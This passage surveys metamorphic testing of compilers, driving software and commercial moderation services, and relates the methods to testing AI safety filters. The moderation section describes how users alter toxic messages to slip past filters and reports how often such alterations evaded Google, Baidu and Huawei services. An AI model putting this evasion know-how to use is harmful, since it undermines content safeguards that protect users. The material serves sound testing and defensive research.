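Yang and colleagues found that every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Developers of open-source compilers fixed almost all the bugs reported to them, and GCC's developers gave 25 the highest priority, which holds up a release. Commercial vendors were less welcoming, so the team mostly reported only a few bugs to each. They put the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

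The remaining faults can be very rare. In an experiment with one million programs, LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for 7.5 percent of them and version 2.8 for 0.0002 percent, or about two programs. Part of that improvement came from fixes to bugs that Csmith had exposed, so the figures don't measure how much LLVM improved on other programs. Common bugs also hide rare ones, and testing went most smoothly when developers fixed the common ones quickly.

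Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of GCC's lines of code that the tests ran only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent. This suggests that many of the new bugs Csmith found were in code that the old tests had already run, but with other combinations of language features. Similarly, it would be a mistake to consider a safety filter tested on a policy category just because a benchmark contains some prompts from it.

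### From a random program to a bug report

Csmith exposed the most distinct crashes when its programs averaged 81 kilobytes, which is far too long for a developer to study. Yang and colleagues concede that developers are right to ignore a wrong-code report based on a large random program. Before reporting such a bug, the tester has to find a small program that the compiler obviously miscompiles.

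Delta debugging, the usual technique for shrinking a failing program, removes part of the program, repeats the test and keeps the removal if the failure persists, until nothing more can be removed. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) found in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* that on C code this typically leaves programs that are too large or even invalid. Suppose the reducer deletes the line "x = 0", and a later line prints x. Reading a variable that has no value is undefined behaviour, so the program may now print different numbers under two compilers without either compiler being wrong. Because the outputs still differ, the reducer keeps the deletion, although the original bug may no longer have anything to do with the difference. The reducer therefore needs to check at each step that the program is still valid. The same problem can arise with prompts. If a tester keeps shortening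 two long paraphrases for as long as the filter stack treats them differently, the cuts may remove the words that made them equivalent.

One published example from the Csmith campaign is short enough that a reader can see the bug without comparing compilers. A function stores 1 in x and 255 in y and returns the result of x > y. It should return 0 (false), but the version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 made it return 1.

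Such a report is good evidence of a fault when developers confirm it, since they know the standard and have little reason to accept extra work. Some of the bugs also seem to have affected real users, since in at least eight cases application developers independently reported a wrong-code bug that Yang and colleagues had already reported.

### Deleting code that never runs

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to test a single compiler by changing the program instead. Regehr, in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, a blog post by one of Csmith's creators, discusses their method as a form of metamorphic testing. Consider this program:

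```c
int main(void) {
    int n, total = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);              /* read n */
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        total += i;
        if (total > 100)
            total = 0;            /* never runs when n is 3 */
    }
    printf("%d", total);
}
```

For the input 3, the program adds 1, 2 and 3 and prints 6. The total never exceeds 100, so the line that resets it never runs. A tester can empty the body of the "if", and the program must still print 6 for the input 3. For the input 20, however, the original prints 0 and the shortened version prints 210. The two are equivalent only for certain inputs, or "modulo" those inputs. In general, programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

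P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

The deletion can change how the compiler treats the rest of the program, because the compiler runs before n is known and must allow for every value. With the reset in place, it must normally keep the loop. Without the reset, the loop only adds the numbers from 1 to n, and an optimizing compiler may replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. If a bug led the compiler to use n(n − 1)/2 instead, the shortened program would print 3. The tester would know which compiler had the bug, because the same one translated both versions.

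Le and colleagues automated this in a tool called Orion. It runs a program, records which lines execute, and randomly deletes some of the unexecuted statements, typically producing about eight variants. It then compiles each variant at five optimization levels and checks the output. Deleting code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour on the chosen inputs, so the variants are valid whenever the original is. Orion therefore needed only about 1,500 lines of code.

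In 11 months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs, marked 35 as duplicates and left 13 unanswered. By March 2014 they had fixed 110. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code. GCC had more confirmed bugs than LLVM (79 against 68), but Le and colleagues also tested GCC more heavily because its developers responded faster.

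All but four of the reports came from variants of Csmith programs. Variants of real software also produced many inconsistencies, but Le and colleagues could reduce only one of them, a crash, to a program worth reporting. They never found out what caused the others.

One bug in Clang, LLVM's C compiler, arose from a conflict between two passes and closely parallels an inconsistency between safety layers. The source program came from GCC's own test suite, and every compiler handled it correctly. Orion deleted some calls that never ran, which made one function short enough for Clang to copy its body into the place that called it. This copying exposed the conflict. According to the developers, one pass then turned the handling of a three-byte record into a single four-byte read. A later pass classified this read as running past the end of the record, treated it as undefined behaviour and left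 out instructions that the program needed. An end-to-end test was enough to reveal the bug, but a developer had to trace it to the two passes.

### Shader compilers and inexact answers

A shader is a small program that calculates the colour of each pixel in a picture. Graphics standards deliberately leave some details open, such as the precision of arithmetic, so two graphics chips may draw slightly different pictures and both be right. Comparing chips would therefore produce many false alarms. In *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (2017), Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues instead tested each compiler against itself, using a tool called GLFuzz, later renamed GraphicsFuzz.

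GLFuzz changes a shader in ways that should not affect the picture. For instance, it may wrap code in a loop that runs once, or insert code behind a condition that is always false when the shader runs but that the compiler can't evaluate in advance. If the picture changes noticeably, the compiler may have a bug. GLFuzz then undoes as many of its changes as it can while the picture remains wrong. This avoids the invalid programs that delta debugging produces, because undoing a harmless change leaves a valid shader. A tester of safety filters could use the same approach by recording every edit to a prompt and reversing the edits one at a time.

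Donaldson and colleagues used 30,000 generated shaders to test 17 combinations of GPU and driver, covering seven GPU designers, and found bugs in all of them. They reported more than 60 bugs, including one that let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs. In several cases the original shader produced the wrong image and a variant produced the right one, so a tester who assumed the original's output was correct would have identified the wrong run as faulty.

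Google acquired the GraphicsFuzz company in 2018. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) describes 18 months of turning GraphicsFuzz's findings into permanent tests for Vulkan, a graphics interface. Vulkan drivers must pass an official suite, which already had more than 550,000 tests. The team added 122 tests that exposed bugs in drivers and related tools, and another 113 that ran driver code the suite had not reached. A shader may pass through a translator and an optimizer before it reaches the driver, so the team sometimes struggled to tell which was at fault. *Industrial Deployment of Compiler Fuzzing Techniques for Two GPU Shading Languages* (Donaldson, Clayton and colleagues) reports that Google has also deployed random testing for compilers of WebGPU's shading language.

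| Campaign | Extent | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith (Yang and colleagues) | 3 years, 11 compilers | More than 325 bugs | Almost all bugs in open-source compilers fixed |
| Orion (Le and colleagues) | 11 months, mainly GCC and LLVM | 195 reports | 147 confirmed, 110 fixed |
| GLFuzz (Donaldson and colleagues, 2017) | 30,000 shaders, 17 configurations | More than 60 bugs | Each of the seven designers confirmed and fixed at least one |
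| GraphicsFuzz at Google (Donaldson and colleagues, 2020) | 18 months | 122 bug-exposing tests | Tests added to the official Vulkan suite |

Rounding also affects deep-learning compilers, which translate neural networks into code for particular chips. In single-precision arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. The reordered sum (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A compiler may reorder long sums to make them faster, so exact equality is too strict a requirement. A tester can instead accept outputs y and y′ that satisfy

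|y − y′| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is an absolute and r a relative tolerance. If the tolerances are too tight, rounding causes false alarms, and if they are too loose, they conceal real faults.

Guard models are neural networks too, so legitimate rounding could move a guard model's score from, say, 0.4999 to 0.5001. If the cut-off is 0.5, the label changes even though the scores agree within any reasonable tolerance. A developer who has the scores can recognize such a case, but an outsider sees only that the label changed.

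### Which technique finds the most bugs

*An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (Chen, Hu et al., 2016) compared three techniques, each run for 90 hours on old versions of GCC and LLVM, starting from the same sequence of Csmith programs. Comparing one compiler's output at different optimization levels found 31 bugs, comparing different compilers found 26, and equivalence modulo inputs found 16.

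Much of the difference came from speed. For each source program, equivalence modulo inputs required 45 compilations, the comparison between compilers 11, and the comparison of optimization levels 5. When Chen and colleagues applied all three checks to the same programs, the comparison between compilers found the most bugs, 34, while the other two found 28 and 16. In the 90-hour runs, each technique also found some bugs that the other two missed. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of Orion, and the ranking might change in a campaign lasting months.

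Five LLVM bugs showed up only in the comparison between compilers, because LLVM produced the same wrong output at every optimization level. A safety filter that misjudges every wording of a request in the same way would likewise pass a test that compares its verdicts across wordings.

The study also shows that the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of bugs. The comparison between compilers produced 1,223 failing programs from only 26 bugs. Of five GCC bugs that the team examined by hand, one accounted for 877 failing programs and three accounted for one each. Chen and colleagues counted bugs by finding the later change to the compiler's code that corrected each failure, and treating failures corrected by the same change as one bug. A thousand violating pairs of prompts could similarly have only a few causes. Grouping them would be harder, though, because retraining a classifier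 changes many decisions at once and leaves no separate correction for each fault.

### Whether the bugs matter in practice

Random programs are unlike ordinary software, so a compiler bug they expose may never affect anyone. To find out, Marcozzi and colleagues took 27 LLVM bugs found by four families of random-testing tools, including Csmith and Orion. They compiled 309 software packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with the compiler from just before and just after each fix.

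The compiler reached the faulty code for all 27 bugs. Only 12 bugs changed any finished program, and those 12 affected about 0.2 percent of functions in total. When the team ran the packages' own tests, one test for the command-line program zsh failed. An extra experiment with the database SQLite produced one more failure, because the compiler had miscompiled the test code, not SQLite itself.

Ten bugs that users had found while compiling real code did no more damage than bugs found with artificial programs. Two of the ten changed a finished program, and one caused a test failure. Both kinds of bug therefore seem to matter about equally, and only rarely. The priority that developers assign to a bug is a poor guide to its effect. Bugs labelled as release blockers changed 0.8 percent of package builds, compared with 6 percent for bugs of normal severity, although the sample included only four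 release blockers. This weakens the case for measuring Csmith's importance by its 25 top-priority bugs.

The tests that come with a package cover only part of what it does, and about 13 percent of the test runs could not take place. More importantly for safety filters, Marcozzi and colleagues did not examine security. They found by manual checking that a miscompilation typically needs very specific circumstances to have any effect. That is reassuring if the circumstances arise by chance, but an attacker may create them deliberately. People who want forbidden content search for unusual wording that gets through, so the frequency of a filter's faults in everyday requests understates the risk.

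### Language models and compiler testing in 2026

In early 2026, 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites, but the agents got stuck at first on the kernel. Compiling it is one large task, so every agent hit the same bug and they overwrote each other's fixes.

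Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used GCC to split up the debugging so that different agents could work on different bugs. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too. Some failures needed a further search because they occurred only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair.

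Developers can locate a fault by replacing suspect parts with trusted ones, and in principle they could do the same with the layers of a safety stack. GCC is reliable enough to serve as the trusted part when testing a compiler, despite its own bugs, but no safety filter is trusted to the same degree. The trusted part is also less useful if the system being tested has copied its mistakes. A review published by the software company Modular calls the new compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and defends its borrowing from earlier compilers.

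Carlini doesn't say how many bugs the comparison with GCC exposed, so the project can't be ranked against the campaigns above. The compiler was also not ready to replace GCC. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and new features often broke old ones.

Language models can write both compilers and test programs, but their code can be fluent without being valid. *A Survey of Modern Compiler Fuzzing* (2023) points out that a program can follow C's grammar and still have more than one interpretation. Testers therefore have to check a model's programs for undefined behaviour as carefully as randomly generated ones. The older methods are spreading to new kinds of software. *QEMI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts equivalence modulo inputs to the software that prepares and runs programs for quantum computers, where testers also lack a reliable source of correct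 answers.

### Whether safety filters meet the same conditions

The compiler campaigns relied on a common standard, valid test inputs, repeatable runs and an easy way to confirm bugs. Safety stacks have a common standard only within one product, because companies' policies differ. The C standard identifies many of the cases it leaves open, so Csmith can avoid them. Content policies seldom list such cases, so testers discover them when reviewers disagree about a reported fault.

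Valid inputs are the hardest to obtain. Orion can run a program to find lines that have no effect on the result, then delete them safely. A prompt has no counterpart to code that never runs, because a language model processes every word and any of them may influence its decision. Some edits come close, such as adding a blank line at the end or saving an uploaded picture in another lossless format. They are safe because they change so little, but that also means they test only a small part of what a filter does. Paraphrases test much more, but someone has to check that they keep the original meaning.

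Repeatability depends on who is testing. A developer can test a saved prompt or finished image on a fixed version of a classifier many times and get nearly the same score. Outsiders usually have to go through the generator, which may produce a different image on every run, so they need repeated runs and statistical tests that compiler testers mostly don't need.

Confirming a violation takes less reading for a safety filter than for a compiler, since two short prompts are quicker to read than even a reduced C program. But the reader may find no rule in the policy that settles whether the violation is a fault. GCC and LLVM keep public records of which reports their developers accepted and fixed. Companies that run safety stacks generally don't, so an outside tester can report a violation and never learn whether it was a fault.

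## Experiments on driving systems

Driving software has more in common with a safety stack than a compiler does. It relies on neural networks, takes messy real-world inputs, and has no published standard that gives the correct output for each input. A car can safely take the same bend at several slightly different steering angles, so a tester has to decide how large a difference between two outputs counts as a violation. The tester also has to decide whether an altered scene still calls for the same driving.

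### Single networks on altered photographs

The first experiments, from 2017 and 2018, are now mostly of historical interest. They tested small neural networks that take a picture from a car's front camera and return a steering angle. Several of the networks came from a public competition held by Udacity, an online school. The networks processed only recorded pictures and did not drive a real or simulated car.

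*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing to three driving networks. The tool starts from an ordinary photograph, calculates how changes to the pixels would affect each network's output, and alters the photograph step by step to make the outputs differ more. It also tries to activate neurons, the network's computing units, that earlier tests left inactive. To keep the pictures realistic, the main experiment let the tool only brighten or darken the whole photograph. Other experiments let it cover part of the view with a rectangle or scatter small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

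From 2,000 starting photographs, the tool produced 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one published example, a network steers left on the original photograph and right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. The counts show that disagreements were easy to reach from ordinary photographs, but they do not estimate how often the networks would disagree in normal traffic, because the tool searched for disagreements.

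The method works less well on systems that are nearly the same. Pei and colleagues tested pairs of networks that classify handwritten digits. When the two training sets differed by one example out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 examples, it needed 257 steps on average to find one. The tool cannot find mistakes that the networks share, but Pei and colleagues thought these were unlikely because developers mostly train their networks independently.

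Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested networks one at a time. They altered competition photographs in seven simple ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. Each photograph came with the steering angle that a human driver had chosen. The network passed if

(θ̂ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the human's angle, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. Because the formula uses the human's angle and not the network's own earlier answer, this is really a labelled test in which the altered picture inherits the label of the original.

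With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 violations across three networks. Fog caused 4,448, rain 741, combinations of changes selected by a search 820, and simple changes 330. One network produced 4,112 violations in fog, nearly two thirds of the total. The choice of λ affected the count even more. For the simple changes, λ = 1 would have given 23,391 violations and λ = 10 would have given three.

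The formula also gives the least accurate network the easiest test, because the tolerance grows with the network's error. Tian and colleagues scaled the angles so that 1 stands for 25°, the sharpest possible turn. If they measured the errors on the same scale, λ = 5 allowed their most accurate network to be off by 12.5° and their least accurate by almost 18°.

Tian and colleagues used a second threshold to remove invalid tests. Rotating a picture a long way can change the correct steering angle, so they ignored any simple change that shifted the network's average error by more than 0.03. But a valid change, such as moderate darkening, would also shift the average if it caused errors on most pictures. The threshold could therefore discard the most serious faults along with the invalid tests.

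Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's weather looked artificial. Its fog resembled smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph, and its rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene. When a network failed on such a picture, nobody could tell whether the cause was the network or the picture. Zhang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on YouTube videos of heavy snow and rain, then used it to redraw the Udacity photographs in that weather. They counted a violation when the predicted steering angle changed by more than a fixed number of degrees.

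| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman look about equally consistent at 10° but very different at 40°. Autumn seems to have broken down, since all its violations in rain exceeded 40°. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test may also be partly responsible, because the generator redraws each frame separately, and Autumn calculates the motion between successive frames before its network processes them. The artificial rain may therefore have created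 apparent motion unlike that of real rain.

None of these tolerances corresponds to a limit of safe driving. If the angle is that of the front wheels, as in DeepTest, a constant error of 9° at low speed would move a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase about a metre sideways within 6 metres, yet it would pass even the strictest of the four. An error of 15° that lasts a twentieth of a second would be a violation, although the next correct steering command could largely undo its effect.

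### Obstacle detection in Baidu Apollo

Apollo is driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that runs on real cars. One part of it detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a 3D cloud of points. The software first uses a detailed map to discard all points outside the region of interest, which is the road surface and junctions where the car could drive. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third step draws a box around each one.

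In a study published in 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun took their metamorphic relation from Baidu's own description of the first step. Let A be a point cloud and A′ the same cloud with a few extra points outside the region of interest. If O and O′ are the sets of obstacles that the software finds inside the region, then

O ⊆ O′.

A speck of dust beside the road must not stop the system from detecting a pedestrian on the road. Checking this relation requires no tolerance, and the follow-up input is valid by construction as long as the points lie outside the region.

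Zhou and Sun ran three experiments, each with 1,000 frames drawn at random from Baidu's recordings. For simplicity, they compared only the number of detected obstacles and counted a violation when adding points reduced it. Adding 10 points per frame caused violations in 2.7 percent of frames, 100 points in 12.1 percent and 1,000 points in 33.5 percent. A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was less than 1 percent of that total. In one frame, adding 10 points caused the system to miss a pedestrian it had previously detected.

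Comparing only the number of detected obstacles misses some violations, because the count stays the same if the software loses a pedestrian and detects an obstacle that isn't there. It could also produce false alarms, for instance if the software merged two boxes that it had wrongly drawn around a single lorry. Random variation between runs probably does not explain most of the violations, because it would have affected all three experiments about equally, whereas the violation rate rose twelvefold with the number of points.

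Zhou and Sun reported the fault on Apollo's public issue tracker on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber car carried the same type of lidar but ran different software, so the Apollo test is not evidence about the cause of that crash. Baidu's team confirmed the error on 19 March and suggested training the network on altered data. Zhang, Towey and colleagues also found inconsistent obstacle detection in Apollo's camera module after changing the brightness of parts of the scene (*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, 2023).

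The lidar experiments did not establish which step was at fault. If the map filter had removed all the extra points, the neural network would have received identical input in both runs. Recording the filter's output would have shown whether any points got past it. Zhou and Sun also left out the later steps, one of which tracks obstacles from frame to frame. The lidar delivers roughly ten frames a second, and a tracker may well keep following an obstacle that is missed in one frame. The 33.5 percent is therefore not the probability that a car would overlook an obstacle.

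### Simulators that disagree

In a simulator the software drives the car, so a tester can look for collisions and near misses instead of comparing steering angles. However, the simulator adds errors of its own. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), several studies have found that the same scenario can end differently when repeated on one simulator or moved to another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such variation to physics calculations, image rendering and changes in the order in which parallel parts of a program run.

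A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input is called flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded its flaky tests, which made up between 1 and 5 percent of test cases, depending on the definition of failure. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that the cause may be the test code and not the driving system. Discarding flaky tests may remove many of the borderline cases, because a car that only just misses a pedestrian is more likely to hit one on the next run than a car that stops well short.

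In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simple and a detailed simulator agree. They ran 592 scenarios on both simulators, using two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Both systems have separate components for tasks such as planning, unlike a network that turns camera images directly into steering. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator produces lidar data in which the software must find the obstacles. The simple simulator supplies the obstacles' exact positions and uses a simplified model of the car's motion.

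The simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios that passed, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error was more common.

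Passing a test in the simple simulator did not reliably predict passing it in the detailed one. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20 percent failed in the detailed simulator for an emergency-braking scenario with Autoware Mini, and 16 percent failed for FrenetiX. In another scenario, where a slower vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, six searches of about 600 tests each in the simple simulator found no failures that were confirmed in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about 320 tests.

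*Simulator Ensembles* describes digital siblings, a framework that runs tests on two simulators and prioritizes results on which both agree, because these should be less flaky. This helps avoid false alarms, but if the two simulators rarely agree on failures, a tester who keeps only joint failures discards most of the real ones. Sorokin and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict where the simulators would agree, ran those scenarios on the simple simulator and sent the rest to the detailed one. This method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer detailed runs.

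### When a perception error becomes a crash

Because Autoware Mini's simple simulator skips obstacle detection, some of the disagreements must reflect the effect of perception on driving. The two simulators also differ in their physics, so the experiment cannot separate the causes. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) isolated one component more cleanly in Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar estimates to locate the vehicle ahead.

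Openpilot's default rule gives the camera priority over the radar unless the car is moving slowly and close to another vehicle. If the camera's confidence that a vehicle is ahead is 50 percent or lower, the system acts as if there is none, whatever the radar reports. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5 percent, so the system discarded the radar reading and the car accelerated into the cyclist. In another crash, a car blocked the road and the camera's confidence was 49.9 percent.

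Zhong and colleagues call it a fusion fault when the combined estimate is clearly further from the truth than the best single sensor. At time t, with sensor readings S₁, S₂ and so on, a combined estimate F, the true value G and a small allowance a, the condition is

min d(Sⱼ, G) + a < d(F, G),

where d measures distance and the minimum is over the sensors. The simulator knows where every vehicle is, so G is available. A fusion error is a crash that the combining rule caused.

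To find the cause of each crash, Zhong and colleagues replayed it with a different rule, which always picks the sensor whose reading is closest to the truth. No real car could use this rule, but if it prevents the crash, the information needed to avoid the crash was already in the system. Ordinary replays were unreliable because messages between the simulator and Openpilot arrived with varying delays, and a change in timing could prevent a crash by itself. They therefore made the communication synchronous, so that each side waits for the other. When they then repeated 100 crashes and 100 runs without a crash, all 200 ended as before.

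The search found 182 distinct fusion errors across two combining rules and two roads. Fusion faults also occurred in many runs that ended safely, for instance when the system misjudged the distance to a distant vehicle. In one of the four settings, they were about as common in runs without a collision as in runs with a fusion error. Zhong and colleagues do not give the overall share of faults that led to a crash, and a search designed to cause crashes would exaggerate it.

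They also wrote an improved rule that gives more weight to the radar and to vehicles about to cut in. It prevented 137 of the 182 crashes without changes to the sensors. This does not show that the new rule is safer overall, because they tested it only on crashes they had already found and did not check whether it causes new ones.

### Are the altered scenes valid?

One objection to testing with generated scenes is that a car may be right to behave differently in them, or that the scenes could never occur. The early driving studies offer little evidence on either point. Tian and colleagues checked by eye the 6,339 violations found by their own tool, DeepTest, and judged 130 (2 percent) to be false alarms. Among the 330 violations from simple changes, they judged 8 percent to be false alarms. They call the check subjective and approximate. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepRoad's images can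 hardly be distinguished from real ones, but they support this with examples and no measurements.

A larger study used independent judges, though it covered image generators in general and not driving scenes. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks with 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The automated validators accepted 84 percent of the generated inputs, leaving 16 percent invalid, more than the 10 percent assumed in the earlier calculation of false alarms. They also found that valid inputs did not always keep their expected label. For example, an image generated from a 3 may still be a valid digit but no longer a 3. A validator that only checks whether an image looks real would miss this change of label, which is the problem that breaks a metamorphic relation.

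Defenders of generated tests can reply that an unrealistic picture may still expose a real weakness. When Tian and colleagues retrained one network with some of their artificial fog and rain, its mean squared error on other pictures made with the same fog filter fell from 0.18 to 0.10, but the network may only have learned to cope with that filter. On the original photographs the error fell from 0.10 to 0.09, which suggests that the retraining did no harm.

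A better solution is to choose changes whose validity does not depend on appearance, as Zhou and Sun did with Apollo. Metamorphic relations can also help remove invalid tests, such as random scenarios with a collision that no driver could avoid. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) cites work by Han and Zhou that uses these relations to identify the genuine faults among generated scenarios. Newer projects rely more on generative models. *AutoMT* (2025) uses multiple language-model agents to automate metamorphic testing of driving systems, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also uses a generative model. This makes tests easier to produce, so checking their validity becomes a larger part of the work.

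The complaint that tolerances are arbitrary is harder to answer for single pictures than for simulated driving. Sorokin and colleagues also had to choose cut-offs. In the cut-in scenario, for example, they counted a failure when the car was less than half a second from a collision. But people can argue sensibly about half a second because, unlike an angle of 10° in one frame, it relates directly to harm.

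### Tolerances and combining rules in safety stacks

A tester who can read a guard model's scores can compare them within a tolerance, as in compiler testing, but should also record the final decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, a shift from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the decision unchanged but may show that the model is sensitive to wording. It is better to publish the counts at several tolerances, as in DeepRoad's table, and to use the same tolerances for every filter in a comparison rather than scale them to each filter's error.

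The safety-filter test closest in validity to the Apollo relation changes something that a layer is specified to ignore. If a company documents that its image classifier judges only the picture, renaming the file must not change the verdict. Few such rules exist for the wording of a request. People who check paraphrases should decide separately whether a user might plausibly write the new prompt and whether the policy treats it the same as the original.

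How an error in one layer affects the user depends on how the layers are combined. If any layer can block a request, a correct "block" stands even when another layer wrongly allows the request, but a single wrong "block" is enough to reject a harmless one. A stack that averages scores, or lets a slower model overrule a fast filter, can discard a correct warning, just as Openpilot discarded the radar reading. A high agreement rate between layers can also mislead, because most requests are harmless. Two filters can agree on nearly all traffic and still disagree on most of the harmful requests, much as the two simulators agreed mainly on the scenarios that passed.

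## Tests of commercial moderation services

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu and other companies sell moderation services that check text, images or audio. The customer, usually a website or an app, sends an item and gets back a label or a score. Most customers use these services to check what people post, but a developer can also use one instead of a guard model, as the input or output classifier of a safety stack. Metamorphic testing requires only sending test items and reading the results, so anyone with an account can do it without seeing inside the service. Wenxuan Wang, a computer scientist, led four metamorphic testing studies of these services between 2023 and 2025.

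### Alterations copied from users

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested text filters. They began with a pilot study of 2,000 English and Chinese messages from research collections, including tweets, spam texts and comments on a shopping site. Three people labelled each message by majority vote. They judged 1,476 messages toxic, which here covers abuse, pornography and malicious advertising. They thought the sender had deliberately altered the wording in 121 of these to get past a filter.

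The team derived eleven metamorphic relations from these 121 messages. Some change individual characters, others replace whole words, and one surrounds the message with harmless text. All have the same output relation: a service that flags the original as toxic must also flag the altered version. The team tested three commercial services: Perspective (from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw), Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud. They also tested two academic models based on BERT, one that detects abuse and one that detects spam.

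In this study, a violation usually shows which decision is wrong. The originals came from collections of toxic text and the service had flagged them, so if an alteration preserved the meaning, the service was wrong to pass the altered version.

### What the error-finding rate measures

The studies report their results as an error-finding rate:

error-finding rate = altered items that the service labels non-toxic ÷ all altered items × 100%.

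The denominator contains only altered versions of items that the same service had flagged in their original form. It excludes harmless items and harmful items the service had originally missed. A service that flagged everything would score 0 percent, the best possible result.

In their summary, Wang and colleagues report rates of up to 83.9 percent for Google, 51 percent for Baidu, 82.5 percent for Huawei and 91.2 percent for the academic models, although their full results include a rate of 52.2 percent for Baidu. The means in the table are unweighted and cover the eleven published rates for single alterations. These rates omit one relation, which every service passed, and include two versions of another.

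| Service and category | Texts tried | Flagged before alteration | Lowest rate | Mean rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 1,633 | 1,306 (80%) | 19.4% | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Google, pornography | 537 | 168 (31%) | 8.3% | 27.0% | 51.6% |
| Baidu, abuse | 1,515 | 985 (65%) | 0% | 18.1% | 38.0% |
| Baidu, pornography | 258 | 153 (59%) | 0% | 26.1% | 42.4% |
| Baidu, spam | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 0% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
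| Huawei, abuse | 1,515 | 598 (39%) | 0% | 46.3% | 77.4% |
| Huawei, pornography | 258 | 142 (55%) | 0% | 33.4% | 49.3% |
| Huawei, spam | 1,000 | 288 (29%) | 0% | 49.4% | 82.5% |

The third column matters as much as the rates, because the error-finding rate ignores texts that a service passed before anyone altered them. Baidu passed 720 of the 1,000 spam messages unaltered, and the most successful alteration got about 146 of the remaining 280 through. Ordinary misses therefore outnumbered violations by almost five to one, though some of the 720 may have been within Baidu's rules. The rate is also hard to compare across services. Of the 1,515 abusive texts, Baidu flagged 985 and Huawei 598, so Huawei's rate is based on a smaller and probably more blatant set.

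The zeros suggest that a commercial service is more than a single classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute them to rules that clean up unusual characters before a neural network processes the text, and cite a Baidu patent describing such rules.

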